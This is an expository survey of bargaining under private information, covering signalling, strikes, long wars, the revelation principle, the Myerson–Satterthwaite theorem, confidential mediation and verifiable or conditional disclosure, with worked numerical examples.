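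Signalling can make a fight more or less likely. When A made the demand and thought B equally likely to be strong or weak, they fought half the time. When B makes the demand, only a strong B fights, and it does so five times out of seven, so the overall chance of a fight falls to 36 percent. But if A thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B is strong, A would make a modest demand and there would be no fight, while having B make the demand raises the chance of a fight to 57 percent. Fearon likewise argues that costly signals do not usually remove the risk of war and may increase it, because a state may have to run a real risk to show that it would fight.

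A and B have a peaceful alternative when A is already fairly sure that B is strong. If A thinks B is 80 percent likely to be strong, a fight is worth 0.2 to A on average, so both types of B could ask for 0.8 and A would accept. A strong B would prefer this to the 0.76 it expects from proving itself, so a state is not always better off removing its opponent's doubts.

A dangerous act may also fail as a signal if the other side doesn't see the danger, as the German chancellor feared in July 1914.

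### Strikes as a form of waiting

Waiting can separate types in the same way if it hurts one type more than the other. In the theory of strikes that Kennan and Wilson (1991) survey in *Bargaining with Private Information*, a firm that says it cannot afford higher wages makes the claim believable by enduring a strike. Cramton, in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, studies a buyer and a seller who are each unsure of the other's preferences, and finds that they must communicate some of what they know before they can agree.

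Suppose a day's work is worth $300 to a profitable firm and $190 to a struggling one, and the contract will last 100 days. The union offers to work for $200 a day from the start, or for $180 a day after a 17-day strike. A profitable firm that settles at once makes $100 a day for 100 days, or $10,000 per worker. Holding out would make it $120 a day for 83 days, or $9,960, so it settles. The struggling firm would lose $10 a day at the higher wage, so it waits and makes $10 a day for 83 days, or $830. If the strike lasted only 16 days, the profitable firm would make $10,080 by holding out, so the lower wage would no longer go only to firms that needed it.

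The union has a reason to end the strike before the 17 days are up. If every profitable firm settles on the first day, the union knows by the second day that a firm still holding out is struggling, and both sides would then gain by agreeing on $180 immediately. A profitable firm that foresaw this would also hold out for a day, and make $11,880. This is the reasoning behind the Coase conjecture, named after the economist Ronald Coase. It implies that a side that can quickly improve its offer cannot learn much from delay, and that agreement should come almost at once.

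Actual strikes last longer than this suggests. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, note that the economist Oliver Hart obtained more realistic strike lengths by assuming a known date after which the firm is much more likely to collapse. Other models let one side refuse to make or answer offers for a fixed time, but they don't explain why anyone would keep to such a refusal, which was the original puzzle.

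### Strikes in the laboratory

Avoiding some strikes would make one side worse off. Suppose two people are dividing a sum that is equally likely to be $10 or $2, and only one of them knows which. If they never strike, the uninformed person can get at most $2, because the other can claim that the sum is small. The uninformed person could get nearly $5 on average by insisting on almost all of the $10, even though this would lead to a strike and leave them with nothing when the sum is $2. If the sums were $10 and $6 instead, the uninformed person would do better by asking for almost $6 than by insisting on almost $10, so a strike would only waste money.

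Economists call an outcome incentive-efficient if no other arrangement would help one side without hurting the other, given that the informed person may lie. Strikes can be incentive-efficient with sums of $10 and $2, but not with $10 and $6.

In *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991) had pairs of people divide a sum that one of them knew, while the other knew only how likely each possible sum was. Strikes could be incentive-efficient in some versions of the game but not in others, and this distinction was very helpful in explaining when strikes occurred. The players also differed a good deal in how generous they were and how they felt about risk, so they were unsure about more than the size of the sum.

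Other experiments suggest that hidden information only partly explains strikes. Sopher (1990), in *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, had people bargain over a sum that shrank with each period of disagreement. Although they had all the information the theory says they needed, strikes were frequent and did not disappear with experience. In *Learning from Strike*, strikes became less common when bargainers could see how earlier negotiations had ended, because they revised their claims. This supports the view that information affects strikes, but because of concerns about fairness, the extra information did not reliably make both sides better off.

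### Learning by fighting

In a war, unlike a strike, the fighting itself can reveal who is stronger. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, models a war as a series of battles, with an offer before each one. The war ends when the two sides agree or when one has lost all its positions. One side does not know how likely it is to win each battle.

Suppose A wins 75 percent of its battles against a moderate opponent and 15 percent against a strong one, and starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that its opponent is strong. If A loses the first battle, that chance becomes

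(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.27.

If A wins a battle, its estimate of the chance that its opponent is strong falls to about 2 percent. A learns something from one battle, but it would never become certain, even after many. It can learn more from a refused offer, because if only a moderate opponent would accept that offer, a refusal proves at once that the opponent is strong. But opponents choose whether to refuse, so a weak state can imitate a strong one by refusing offers more easily than by winning battles, which it can't do for long.

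In Slantchev's account, fighting stops being useful once the two sides agree closely enough on their chances. They need not agree on who would eventually win, and neither has to expect defeat. The account also suggests why a weak state might attack a much stronger one. The stronger state will offer more than it would if it knew the truth, as long as it thinks the weak state may be tougher than it really is. An opponent that really is tough does worse than it would with full information, because it has to fight to prove its strength.

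Slantchev (2006) corrected a mistake in the original proof in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003). In the 2003 version, a moderate opponent soon made an acceptable offer and only a strong one held out. The corrected analysis shows that patient opponents of both types may make demands they know A will refuse. In one example, where A holds six of ten positions, a moderate opponent expects a payoff of 0.56 from making such a demand and then receiving A's next offer, but only 0.26 from an honest proposal that A would accept. Slantchev says that his conclusions stand. The general one does, but the opponent's offers reveal its type less readily than he first thought.

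### Why do some wars last for years?

If fighting reveals information, wars that start because of hidden information should end once the two sides have learnt enough. Powell objects that many wars go on much longer than that. The 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, though 13 lasted three years or more. Civil wars are harder to explain this way, since 70 of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Powell quotes Fearon's own judgement that by then the fighters usually know each other well.

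Powell also objects to the usual models' implication that a fully informed state always prefers concessions to war, however large the concessions have to be. In these models, the opponent will accept what it would have got by fighting, and the state that concedes benefits from avoiding war. His counterexample is again Britain in 1939. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's wish for land in the east that "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Powell allows that Germany may have been unsure of Britain's resolve in 1939, but he finds this a poor explanation of Germany's plans for an all-out attack in the summer of 1940.

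The most direct reply to the Coase reasoning is that it depends on what each side is hiding. Fearon and Jin study a government that makes offers to a rebel group while they fight. If the group is hiding only its costs of fighting, the Coase reasoning applies, and the war ends almost immediately when the government can make offers in quick succession. If the group is hiding its strength, the war can last for years. The government's prospects in the war then depend on how strong the group is, so it may prefer fighting to making a generous offer.

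In *Long Wars*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) calculate how much fighting this requires, whatever bargaining procedure the two sides use. Suppose a country's income is 1 a year in peacetime. During a war, the government gets 0.5, the rebels get 0.3 and the fighting destroys the remaining 0.2. The rebels can never overthrow the government, and the government can defeat them only if they are weak, in which case they collapse at a rate of 20 percent a year. Both sides discount the future at 5 percent a year.

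Measured as a steady yearly income, fighting to the end is worth 0.3 to a strong group and 0.06 to a weak one. It is worth 0.5 to the government against a strong group and 0.9 against a weak one. If the government thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the group is weak, fighting is worth 0.8 to it on average. Both types would accept an offer of 0.3, but that would leave the government only 0.7, so it will not make that offer at the start.

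The limit on how soon they can settle comes from adding up what everyone must get:

- The government needs at least 0.8 on average, and a strong group, which has a 25 percent chance of being the one it faces, needs at least 0.3. This leaves at most (1 − 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.3)/0.75, or about 0.167, for a weak group.
- A weak group that pretends to be strong and gets 0.3 after t years can expect 0.06 + 0.24e^(−0.25t). The second term shrinks because the group may collapse before the settlement, and because a later settlement is worth less.
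- For pretending to bring no more than 0.167, t must be at least 3.2 years.

So if the government is to settle with a strong group on a fixed date, that date must be more than three years away. They could sometimes settle earlier, but a strong group would still face at least a 56 percent chance of having to fight, even if the two sides could exchange offers every hour.

Outside help for the rebels can lengthen this delay. If a weak group would collapse at a rate of 40 percent a year, the minimum delay is 2.4 years. Training that halves the rate lengthens the delay to 3.2 years, because a weak group then risks less by pretending to be strong. Cutting the rate to 5 percent removes the need to fight, because the government would gain too little from fighting a weak group to withhold the generous offer. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that a third party that wants a short war should give substantial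 help or none.

These results rebut the claim that hidden information can produce only short wars, but they do not show that it explains actual long wars. In the example, a government that learnt only from the group's survival would still think after 3.2 years that the group was more likely to be weak than strong. If real fighters know each other well by then, as Fearon suggested, something else must keep the war going.

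Part of the answer may be that neither side can trust a settlement. Fearon and Jin also consider a government that can return to war after the rebels accept an offer, so that a weak group again risks worse terms by accepting. The government may make serious offers at first, but it soon turns to offers that everyone knows the rebels will reject. The war continues until the group has survived long enough to convince the government that the group is probably strong, and the government suddenly offers acceptable terms. This pattern fits many wars, in which the two sides hold to incompatible aims for years and then go quickly to a peace conference. But it also supports much of Powell's argument, because the long period without serious offers depends on the government's inability to promise that it will not return to war.

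Commitment problems, in which the sides cannot trust each other's promises, do not fully explain war either. Fearon notes that if they were the only problem, a war should end only when one side wins or when something outside the war makes agreements enforceable. Yet most wars between states, and perhaps a third of civil wars, end in negotiated settlements. Gartzke similarly asks how fighting makes promises believable if two states fight because they cannot trust each other's promises. The most plausible account of long wars probably needs both private information and commitment problems, and Powell himself suggests that the two may work together.

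### Predicting individual wars

Gartzke argues that nobody can tell beforehand which crises will end in war. His argument still holds when states can send signals. A state that shows how determined it is no longer has to fight to prove it, so countries that are better at signalling should fight less often. Among states that fail to show their determination, one that will fight still looks the same beforehand as one that is bluffing.

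In the example with B's demand, A chooses at random whether to accept when a strong B asks for 0.9. This makes the outcome of any one crisis unpredictable, but the overall risk of a fight can still be calculated. If A's chance of winning is s higher against a weak B than against a strong one, the chance that a strong B has to fight is at least s/(s + cA + cB), where cA and cB are the two sides' costs of fighting. With s at 0.5 and costs of 0.1 each, this minimum is the 71 percent found above. With costs of 0.2 each, it falls to 56 percent.

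Single cases are weak evidence for or against the theory. If two crises involve the same hidden information and the same reasons to bluff, and only one ends in war, the peaceful one does not refute the theory. Gartzke therefore prefers large samples that include peacefully resolved crises. In 1904 and 1914, leaders misjudged their opponents and had reasons to mislead them, but these cases cannot show how often such conditions lead to war.

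## Whether better negotiation rules can remove the loss

How often agents fight depends partly on the rules they bargain under. In the weak-or-strong example, with B equally likely to be weak or strong, the chance of a fight was 50 percent when A made the demand and 36 percent when B did. Sealed offers, an arbitrator or a longer exchange of proposals might lower it further. Economists can't check every possible set of rules one at a time, but they can use a shortcut called the revelation principle.

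### The revelation principle

Under any bargaining rules, two agents are in equilibrium when no type of either agent would gain by changing its plan. A coordinator could replace the bargaining by having each agent privately report its type, working out what those types would have done in that equilibrium, and carrying out the result. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) explain in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* why honest reporting is then an equilibrium. If an agent could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained under the old rules by acting like the type it pretended to be, so the old plans would not have been an equilibrium.

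Economists call rules incentive compatible if no type of agent gains by reporting itself as another type. Any outcome that agents can reach in equilibrium under some set of rules, they can also reach under incentive-compatible rules where they only report their types. So if no incentive-compatible rules guarantee peace, no form of haggling, signalling or talking will guarantee it either.

A coordinator may have to start fights to get honest answers. When A demands 0.8 from a B of unknown strength, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights. A coordinator that produces the same outcomes asks B whether it is strong, then starts a fight if B says yes and gives A 0.8 if B says no. A weak B answers honestly only because claiming to be strong would bring a fight.

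### Why some worthwhile trades must fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite apply the principle to a seller who owns a single item and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the item is worth to them, but only how likely each possible value is for the other. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere within some range, and both traders are risk-neutral. Their theorem has three further conditions:

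- The two ranges overlap, so it is not certain in advance which of the two values the item more.
- Either trader can stay away if, knowing their own value, they expect to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money to it.

Under these conditions, no rules can ensure that the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Suppose that the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and that some rules did produce every worthwhile trade. A buyer who values the item at $60 would get it 60 percent of the time, because the seller values it less that often. A buyer who values it at $61 could claim to value it at $60 and get it just as often, on the same terms, and it would be worth $1 more to him. To keep him honest, the rules must let him expect about 60 cents more than the $60 buyer expects.

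Adding up these steps from $0 shows that a buyer with a value of v must expect to gain at least v²/200. That is $50 for a buyer with a value of $100, and $16.67 on average over all buyers. The seller can exaggerate her value in the same way, so she must also expect to gain at least $16.67 on average. Together they must expect at least $33.33, but trade creates only $16.67 on average, including meetings with nothing to gain. The rules would therefore need an outside subsidy of at least $16.67 per meeting on average.

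The impossibility result depends on which values the buyer and seller might have. If the seller's value never exceeded $40 and the buyer's was never below $60, a fixed price of $50 would always work. Myerson and Satterthwaite also describe a case where the ranges overlap but most values never occur. The seller's value is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, each equally likely. A fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile trade, but if the values in between had even a small chance of occurring, full efficiency would be impossible.

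The freedom to stay away is just as important. If the traders had to sign up before learning their values, each could pay a fee of $8.33 towards the subsidy and still expect to gain $8.33. But a buyer who already knows that his value is below about $41 expects to lose by paying the fee.

### The best that two traders can do

If some worthwhile trades must fail, the loss is smallest when they are the ones that would gain the least. In the example with values from $0 to $100, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least $50 on average in the trades that happen. When the rules let a buyer with a value of v trade, they must also leave more of the gain to every buyer with a higher value, since any of them could claim a value of v. Averaged over all trades, the buyer must therefore keep 100 − v and, by the same reasoning, a seller with a value of w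 must keep w. These amounts add up to 100 − (v − w), and the gap v − w has to cover them on average, so it must average at least $50.

If every worthwhile trade happened, the gap would average only $33. If trade happens only when the gap is at least g, the average is g + (100 − g)/3, which reaches $50 when g is $25. The best possible rules therefore produce a trade only when the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller. Such trades happen in 28 percent of meetings and gain $50 each on average, or $14.06 per meeting. That is 27/32, or 84 percent, of the $16.67 per meeting that would be gained if every worthwhile trade happened.

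A simple auction can reach this limit. In the double auction that Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) study in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, the buyer and seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

To find the buyer's best offer b, suppose the seller's asking prices are spread evenly upwards from a lowest price L. If the buyer raises his offer by $1, he may reach a seller he would have just missed, and gain v − b. But he also pays 50 cents more to any seller asking between L and b, with whom he would have traded anyway. These effects balance when v − b = (b − L)/2, so his best offer is

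b = (2/3)v + L/3.

By the same reasoning, a seller with a value of w asks (2/3)w + H/3, where H is the highest offer any buyer makes. The lowest asking price, L, comes from a seller with a value of $0, so L = H/3. The highest offer comes from a buyer with a value of $100, so H = $66.67 + L/3. Solving these two equations gives L = $25 and H = $75. The buyer therefore offers (2/3)v + $8.33 and the seller asks (2/3)w + $25, and they trade exactly when v is at least $25 more than w.

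For example, a seller who values an item at $40 asks $51.67. A buyer who values it at $70 offers $55, and they trade at $53.33. A buyer who values it at $60 offers only $48.33, so that buyer and the seller miss a trade that would have gained them a combined $20. Both traders misstate what the item is worth to them, yet no rules that induce honest reports would do better on average. A coordinator could get the same results from honest traders by adjusting their reports for them and setting the price at a third of the sum of their two values and $50.

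The table compares several sets of rules for the same two traders.

| Rules | When the item changes hands | Share of worthwhile trades made | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside subsidy of $16.67 per meeting | Buyer's value is higher | 100% | 100% |
| Double auction | Buyer's value is at least $25 higher | 56% | 84% |
| Seller names a price | Buyer's value is at least halfway from the seller's value to $100 | 50% | 75% |
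| Fixed price of $50 | Seller's value is below $50 and buyer's is above it | 50% | 75% |
| Broker who maximises her own profit | Buyer's value is at least $50 higher | 25% | 50% |

The broker keeps half of the gain in the last row, so the traders get only a quarter of what was possible. The figure for the double auction also depends on what the traders expect of each other. If every seller asked $100 and every buyer offered $0, no trader could gain by changing only their own price, and nothing would sell.

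An early version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several proofs that the loss disappears as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. In the current version, Garratt and Pycia show that even two traders can sometimes avoid the loss, if they dislike risk enough or if an extra dollar is worth much less to them when they are richer.

### Rules that guarantee peace

In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay use the same method to ask whether any form of negotiation could rule out war. Preventing war is in one way easier than arranging a sale, because there is always some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. But it is harder in another way, because a state can learn about its opponent from the final terms and still go to war, whereas a trader usually has to honour a signed contract.

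In the weak-or-strong example, if the rules never lead to a fight, both types of B must expect the same share, because otherwise the type with the smaller share would imitate the other. A strong B can get 0.7 by fighting, so both types must get at least 0.7, which leaves A at most 0.3.

A will accept a settlement worth 0.3 to it only if it expects no more than that from fighting. A fight is worth 0.6 to A against a weak B and 0.1 against a strong one. If A thinks B is strong with probability q, it expects 0.6 − 0.5q from a fight, which is at most 0.3 when q is at least 0.6. When q is below 0.6, no rules can guarantee peace if either side is free to fight.

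When q is between 0.6 and 5/7, the outcome depends on who sets the terms. At 0.65, A would rather take 0.3 than fight, so an arbitrator who proposed that split would prevent a fight. But if A makes the demand, it asks for 0.8, because doing so gives it 0.345 on average even though a strong B would reject it and fight. Above 5/7, A asks for only 0.3 even when it sets the terms.

More destructive fights make peace easier to guarantee. With q at one half, fighting must destroy at least 0.25 in total, slightly more than the 0.2 in the example. An outsider could also make peace possible with a subsidy. A needs 0.35 and B needs 0.7, so a subsidy of 0.05 would let both accept, whereas A's gamble would destroy 0.1 on average. The subsidy can also exceed the average loss from fighting. If q were 0.3, it would have to be 0.15, although the gamble would destroy only 0.06 on average.

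If only the costs of fighting are private, an arbitrator can always keep the peace by proposing a split that matches the known odds of winning. Fey and Ramsay prove that when a side's cost could be as low as zero, any rules that always prevent war must give that side this same share on average, whatever its actual cost. A side can get more when its costs are low than when they are high only if there is some risk of war, so a state that expects its low costs to win it a better deal may reject an arbitrator.

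Fey and Ramsay illustrate the two situations with historical cases. In the 1930s Britain was fairly well informed about German armaments but unsure how far Hitler would go. In 1973 Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they didn't know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. In the model, arbitration can always settle a dispute if the only obstacle is uncertainty about how far an opponent will go, but not always if the uncertainty is about how well an opponent will fight.

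### A mediator who hears both sides in confidence

Better rules may make war less likely even where they cannot guarantee peace. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models a dispute in which each side may be weak or strong. A mediator speaks to each side privately and then either proposes a settlement or quits. She has no money, no information of her own and no power to enforce anything, but in this model she can prevent as many wars as an arbitrator whose decisions are binding.

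The same method works in the weak-or-strong example when q is one half. Suppose B tells the mediator its type and she follows a plan that both sides know:

- If B says it is strong, she proposes 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B two times out of three. Otherwise she quits, and the two sides fight.
- If B says it is weak, she proposes that same split four times out of nine. Otherwise she proposes 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

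B has no reason to lie, because a weak B expects about 0.53 whether it lies or tells the truth, and a strong B gets 0.7 either way. When the mediator offers A 0.3, A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is strong. Fighting would be worth exactly 0.3, so A is willing to accept. When she offers 0.6, A knows that B is weak, but it is still willing to accept because fighting a weak B is also worth 0.6. Fights happen only when the mediator quits, so their overall chance is one in six, and no other rules could make it lower.

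An arbitrator with the power to enforce her decisions could give every weak B about 0.53. Without that power the plan would fail, because A would learn from the terms that B was weak and would fight for 0.6 instead of accepting 0.47. The mediator avoids this by sometimes offering the same terms whichever type B is. This also makes it safer for B to admit weakness, since A may never find out. If B had to tell A directly, admitting weakness would leave B with only 0.4, and it would take many more fights to keep weak Bs from claiming to be strong.

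The mediator must be willing to walk away from an agreement that both sides would accept. When she quits after B says it is strong, a split of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B would leave each at least as well off as fighting. But if she always proposed that split, every weak B would claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that a mediator who cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. She must also be impartial. Powerful states that mediate often have favourites and can use money or threats, though Hörner and colleagues note that single states account for less than a third of mediators.

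Confidential mediation also adds nothing when only the costs of fighting are private. It works by keeping A unsure of its chance of winning, and B's cost of fighting doesn't affect that chance.

Hörner and colleagues suggest that the value of confidentiality may explain why mediation is so common. Mediators were involved in 30 percent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46 percent of those after 1990. These figures only weakly support the theory, because states may also want a mediator's money, influence or political cover.

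Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested the theory in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*. Pairs of people divided a resource, and each person privately knew whether they were weak or strong. Some pairs exchanged messages, while others sent their messages to a computer that followed the best mediation plan, which the researchers had explained to everyone. People were more honest with the computer, particularly in admitting weakness, but they did not reach peaceful agreements more often.

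Casella and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the plan's fragility. In the example above, A is only just willing to accept 0.3. If even a few weak Bs claimed to be strong, the chance that an offer of 0.3 came with a strong B would fall below 60 percent, and A would do better to fight. In the experiment, people's departures from the theory lowered their own payoffs only slightly but led to many more conflicts.

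A more cautious plan might still work if some Bs lied. In one such plan, the mediator would quit 40 percent of the time when B says it is strong, and would offer a B that says it is weak the larger share only one time in three. If all Bs were honest, the chance of a fight would rise from 17 to 20 percent, but A would still accept 0.3 if up to a quarter of weak Bs lied. Another experiment would be needed to test whether real people lie that rarely.

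### Bargaining in the laboratory

When people cannot talk, their behavior in a double auction fits the theory fairly closely. Radner and Schotter (1989), in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, found in eight experiments that people captured a large part of the possible gain. Their bids broadly matched the equilibrium derived above, in which bids rise linearly with values. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) also found good agreement with Chatterjee and Samuelson's predictions when people bargained over 50 rounds.

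When people can talk before submitting their prices, they do better than the theorem allows. Valley, Thompson and colleagues found this in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (2002), especially among people who met face to face. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman also found that communication helps people do better than economic theory predicts, in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*.

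Valley and colleagues explain that the pairs used talk to agree on a single price that reflected both of their values. A buyer with a value of $60 and a seller with a value of $40 would fail to trade in the silent auction. If they tell each other their values, they can both write down $50 and gain $10 each. But coordination alone cannot explain the result, because the 84 percent limit applies to every equilibrium. A selfish buyer would say that his value was $50 and try to pay $45, so pairs can beat the limit only if at least some people pass up such chances.

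McGinn and colleagues point to reciprocity, in which one person's openness encourages the other to be open too. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining*, Saran looks for an explanation that requires fewer honest people. His model adds a small proportion of traders who always reveal their true values and say they are keen to trade, while everyone else talks strategically and claims a tougher position. Under either explanation, the experiments do not contradict the theorem, because it assumes that everyone will lie whenever lying benefits them. But the experiments show that the theorem poorly predicts what people achieve when they can talk, at least for the stakes and settings that researchers have tested.

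Hiding information can also help. Comola and Fafchamps (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets*, let people bargain without seeing how much others bid. This doubled efficiency compared with a market without bargaining. Some players still lost deals by holding out for a larger share of a gain whose size they did not know.

Rules that reward honesty do not always produce it. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes people who kept shading their bids even when telling the truth was their best choice whatever the other side did. The paper suggests that an innate bias towards strategic misrepresentation may be the cause, and tests whether presenting the information differently leads people to bid more honestly.

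## Verifiable disclosure and its limits

A coordinator who cannot check what agents tell her must sometimes start a fight or block a worthwhile trade to keep them honest. She would not have to if agents could prove their types, as when a state lets inspectors count its missiles or a company opens its books to an auditor. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. An agent may disclose as much or as little as it likes, but it cannot prove something false.

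### How silence gives an agent away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that the option of proving one's type can be enough for every type to become known. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 or $4,000. Only the seller knows its value, but she has a mechanic's report that she can show for free. Buyers pay whatever they expect the car to be worth.

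If no seller showed her report, buyers would pay the average, $2,500. The owner of a $4,000 car would then do better to show hers. Once she does, buyers know that a car without a report is worth at most $3,000, so they pay only $2,000 for one, and the owner of the $3,000 car shows her report too. Buyers now pay $1,500 for a car without a report, so the owner of the $2,000 car also shows hers. Only the $1,000 car is left, so buyers know its value even though its owner shows no report.

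This chain of inference is called unravelling. In a dispute, if a strong B proves its strength whenever it can, A can conclude that a B that offers no proof is weak, and make its demand accordingly. A then never has to gamble on B's strength, so the two don't fight.

### What breaks the chain

Sellers may stay silent because proof is expensive. If the mechanic's report costs $600, the owner of the $2,000 car would net only $1,400 by showing it. She does better by keeping quiet and taking the $1,500 that buyers pay when they cannot tell the two cheapest cars apart.

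Buyers may also be unsure whether the seller has a report. Suppose half of all sellers have none, whatever their car is worth. A missing report is then weaker evidence of a bad car, and buyers pay about $2,170 without one. The owner of a $2,000 car who has a report hides it, because buyers can't tell them from a seller who has none.

Unravelling can fail even when proof is free and available to everyone, if the listener has only a few options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a product whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller profits only from a premium bundle, which the buyer takes if she expects a quality of at least 0.75. If every seller above 0.5 proves only that his quality is above 0.5, the buyer expects 0.75 and buys. A seller with a quality of 0.95 gains nothing by proving more, so a seller with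 0.55 can pool with him and make the sale too. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, but not the only one. An opponent that can only attack or hold back is in much the same position as this buyer.

For full unravelling, silence must also have a worst interpretation. A weak state may want to pass for a strong one to win concessions, while a strong state wants to pass for a weak one to keep the advantage of surprise. If A treats silence as weakness, the strong state stays silent, and if A treats it as strength, the weak one does. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) cites a proof that full unravelling is guaranteed when there are no such cycles of types that want to pass for one another.

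### An inspection that shows too much

Proof can also expose something the other side could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton take the weak-or-strong dispute from Slantchev and Tarar and give B a vulnerability. As before, A would beat a weak B seven times out of ten and a strong B two times out of ten, and a fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

Suppose B's weak point is at one of two sites, and A thinks each is equally likely. If A makes a surprise attack on the right site, A gains 0.05 and B loses 0.15. If it attacks the wrong one, A loses 0.1. A would lose 0.025 on average by guessing, so it attacks only if it knows the site. But inspectors who look closely enough to judge B's army will also find its weak point.

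If a strong B lets the inspectors in, A demands 0.3, the most a strong B would concede. B keeps 0.7, but A then attacks the weak point and B ends up with 0.55. If B keeps the inspectors out and A thinks B is less than 5/7 likely to be strong, A demands 0.8, and a strong B fights and expects 0.7. A strong B therefore refuses inspection. A weak B refuses too, so A learns nothing from the refusal, and war follows whenever B is strong.

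The war depends on who sets the terms as well as on the weak point. Because A makes the only demand, it leaves a strong B with exactly what B would get by fighting, and keeps the whole 0.2 that they save by avoiding war. A strong B would therefore gain nothing from an inspection even if it had no weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that such a country would prefer to prove its strength, but under these rules it would be indifferent. Any exposure of a weak point is then enough to make it refuse. If the two sides shared the saving equally, a strong B would keep 0.8 after an inspection, and would allow one as long as the exposure reduced its payoff by less than 0.1.

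Inspection would also be safe if B could prove its strength without revealing anything else, but states often find this hard to do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this difficulty is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it endangers the monitored state.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War, even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learnt to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which they could count through ordinary espionage. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study, including that of the Cold War, account for almost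 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries. Their model is about hidden arming rather than hidden strength, but states refuse inspectors for the same reason in both cases.

Two sides can disagree even about the number of inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections were useful, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

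### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a remedy. B allows inspection only if A has already committed to a settlement for each type the inspectors might find and to not exploiting B's weak point.

Suppose A commits to giving B 0.75 if it proves to be strong and 0.2 if it proves to be weak. A strong B gets 0.05 more than it would from fighting, and a weak B gets the same 0.2 as before. If the two types are equally likely, A expects 0.525, compared with 0.45 from its gamble, and they never fight. Without proof, no bargaining rules could guarantee peace at these odds, because a weak B would claim to be strong.

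To state the general result, DiGiovanni and Clifton define a commitment device as a rule that an agent chooses once it knows its own type and cannot change afterwards. The rule uses the other agents' chosen devices to determine which of those agents the agent proves its type to and what it then does. Its action can also depend on a public random signal, which lets agents toss a coin.

Let t be the list of all the agents' types and let m be a plan that specifies what everyone does for each possible list. If agent j has type tj, its expected payoff from the plan is

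Uj(tj) = E[uj(t, m(t)) | tj],

where uj is j's payoff and E[… | tj] is an average over the other agents' possible types. The theorem is that devices can bring about the plan in equilibrium exactly when, for each agent j, the others have some way π of punishing j such that

Uj(tj) ≥ max over a of E[uj(t, a, π) | tj] for every type tj,

where a is whatever j does in response. In words, agents can achieve any outcome that is physically possible, as long as each expects at least as much as it could secure if all the others turned against it. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems.

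To prove it, DiGiovanni and Clifton give every agent a device with the same instructions. If all the others have chosen the matching device, the agent proves its type to them and follows the plan. If one of them has chosen a different device, the agent proves its type only to the rest and joins them in punishing that one. An agent that chooses a different device learns nothing about the others and gets no more than the right-hand side above, so no agent has a reason to switch.

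Bargaining without proof would need a further condition, incentive compatibility. For every type sj that agent j might pretend to be,

Uj(tj) ≥ E[uj(t, m(sj, the others' types)) | tj].

The theorem does not need this condition, because the terms depend on what an agent proves, not on what it reports. A weak B would still want the 0.75 meant for a strong B but cannot prove that it is strong. By the same reasoning, a buyer and a seller who could prove their values in this way could make every worthwhile trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that this is impossible when traders can only report their values.

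Conditional disclosure can help even when nobody has a weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two firms that bid for a prize and must pay their bids whether they win or lose, as rival lobbyists do. Each firm's value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm proves its value. A firm with a value of 0.8 then bids 0.32, wins 80 percent of the time and expects to gain 0.32. If both firms could disclose their values on condition that the firm with the higher value wins for a token payment, a firm with a value of 0.8 would expect to gain almost 0.64.

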